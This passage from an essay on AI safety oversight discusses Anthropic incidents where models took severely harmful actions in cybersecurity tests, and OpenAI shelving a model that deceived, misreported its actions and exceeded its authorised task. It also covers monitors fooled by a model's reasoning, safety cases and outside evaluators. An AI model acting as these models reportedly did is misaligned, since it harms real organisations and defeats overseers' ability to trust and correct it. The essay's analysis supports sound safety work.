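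The six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of those in the first review. Someone who read 300 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing one of the six. But this average is misleading because most of the runs lacked the circumstances that led to the incidents. When Anthropic later built a simulated test modelled on them, Claude Mythos 5, the model it was most worried about, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real and had no permitted way to succeed.

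Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test's setup and not in the models' willingness to do harm. The models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. At the end of August, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also said that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

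In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they said. On closer study, it found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It also conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 kept trying even after being told that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. A false belief that they were in a simulation therefore does not fully explain the models' behaviour.

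These admissions show too much confidence in a claim and in a safeguard, but they do not establish that normalisation of deviance was the cause. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, which looks like Vaughan's pattern. But it had also acted on some warnings. In February it discarded three days of training on another model after seeing signs that the model was cheating to earn rewards.

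Adding more safeguards helps less than it seems if they can fail for the same reason. If each of three layers independently misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, only 1 in 1,000 gets through. If all three miss the same actions, 1 in 10 gets through. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

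### The release that OpenAI shelved

Deciding whether to release a model is easier when tests find a clear fault than when they find none. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

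OpenAI could justify shelving the release without testing every possible use, because a fault found in a few realistic tasks is already a reason to wait. A company needs much broader tests to conclude from a clean result that a model is safe. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI's tests could find some faults and that the company would act on them, but it is little evidence about the faults those tests miss.

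The decision was also easier than some future ones may be. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hoped to reuse the same underlying model for later versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. It still put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic had just released a strong rival.

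### Safety cases

A team that has built a safeguard may not be the best judge of it, especially with a launch date approaching. One remedy is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The team has to write down each claim and the evidence for it, so a critic can challenge a specific step. Anthropic's incidents, for example, began because nobody had adequately checked the claim that the model could not reach the internet.

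OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In its guidelines, the company tries to build disagreement into the process. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people responsible for the training have to answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, training stops automatically.

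Assigning a colleague to write a dissenting report makes disagreement part of their job, so it takes less courage. But that colleague often shares the team's assumptions and reasons for wanting a launch, and nobody has published evidence that such reports have changed a decision.

A safety case can also increase false confidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what its authors already believe. They criticise many existing AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release and arguing that a model is safe because its developer can't find a problem. Aircraft engineers rely on tests too, but also on decisions made throughout a plane's design to reduce danger. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues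 reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired.

The British Nimrod, a military aircraft, shows how badly a safety case can fail. One Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its makers had completed a safety case the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to test that assumption.

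Dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades, which is a reason to take them seriously. But these industries also adopted many other precautions, so their long use of safety cases doesn't show how many accidents the safety cases prevented. There is even less evidence about how well safety cases work for AI.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders have less reason to defend a company's safeguards, and there is some direct evidence that they find faults the company has missed. In a trial that ended in August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI. The researchers found several new weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.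 By Anthropic's own account, testing by British and American government bodies "materially improved" the security of its systems.

Such findings show that a team's understanding of its safeguards was incomplete, but they are not evidence that outside evaluation reduces serious incidents. Nobody seems to have compared similar systems with and without it. Outsiders also make mistakes, and when two organisations share a task, each can assume that the other has checked. An outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations, and the error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

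Evaluators also depend on what AI companies let them see and publish. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR the same kind of access to internal systems that Anthropic employees have. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

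Under its agreement, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers can at least tell when evidence is missing.

Outside evaluators could also help estimate how complete a team's own search for weaknesses has been. Suppose a team lists 20 weaknesses in its safeguards, and evaluators who have not seen the list find 10, of which 5 are on it. The team had found half of the weaknesses the evaluators found, so it has probably found about half of all there are. That suggests a total of about 40, of which the two groups together have found 25 and missed 15. The real number missed is probably higher, because both groups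 tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to find. To make this estimate, the team has to write its list before the evaluators arrive, and somebody has to publish how much the two lists overlap.
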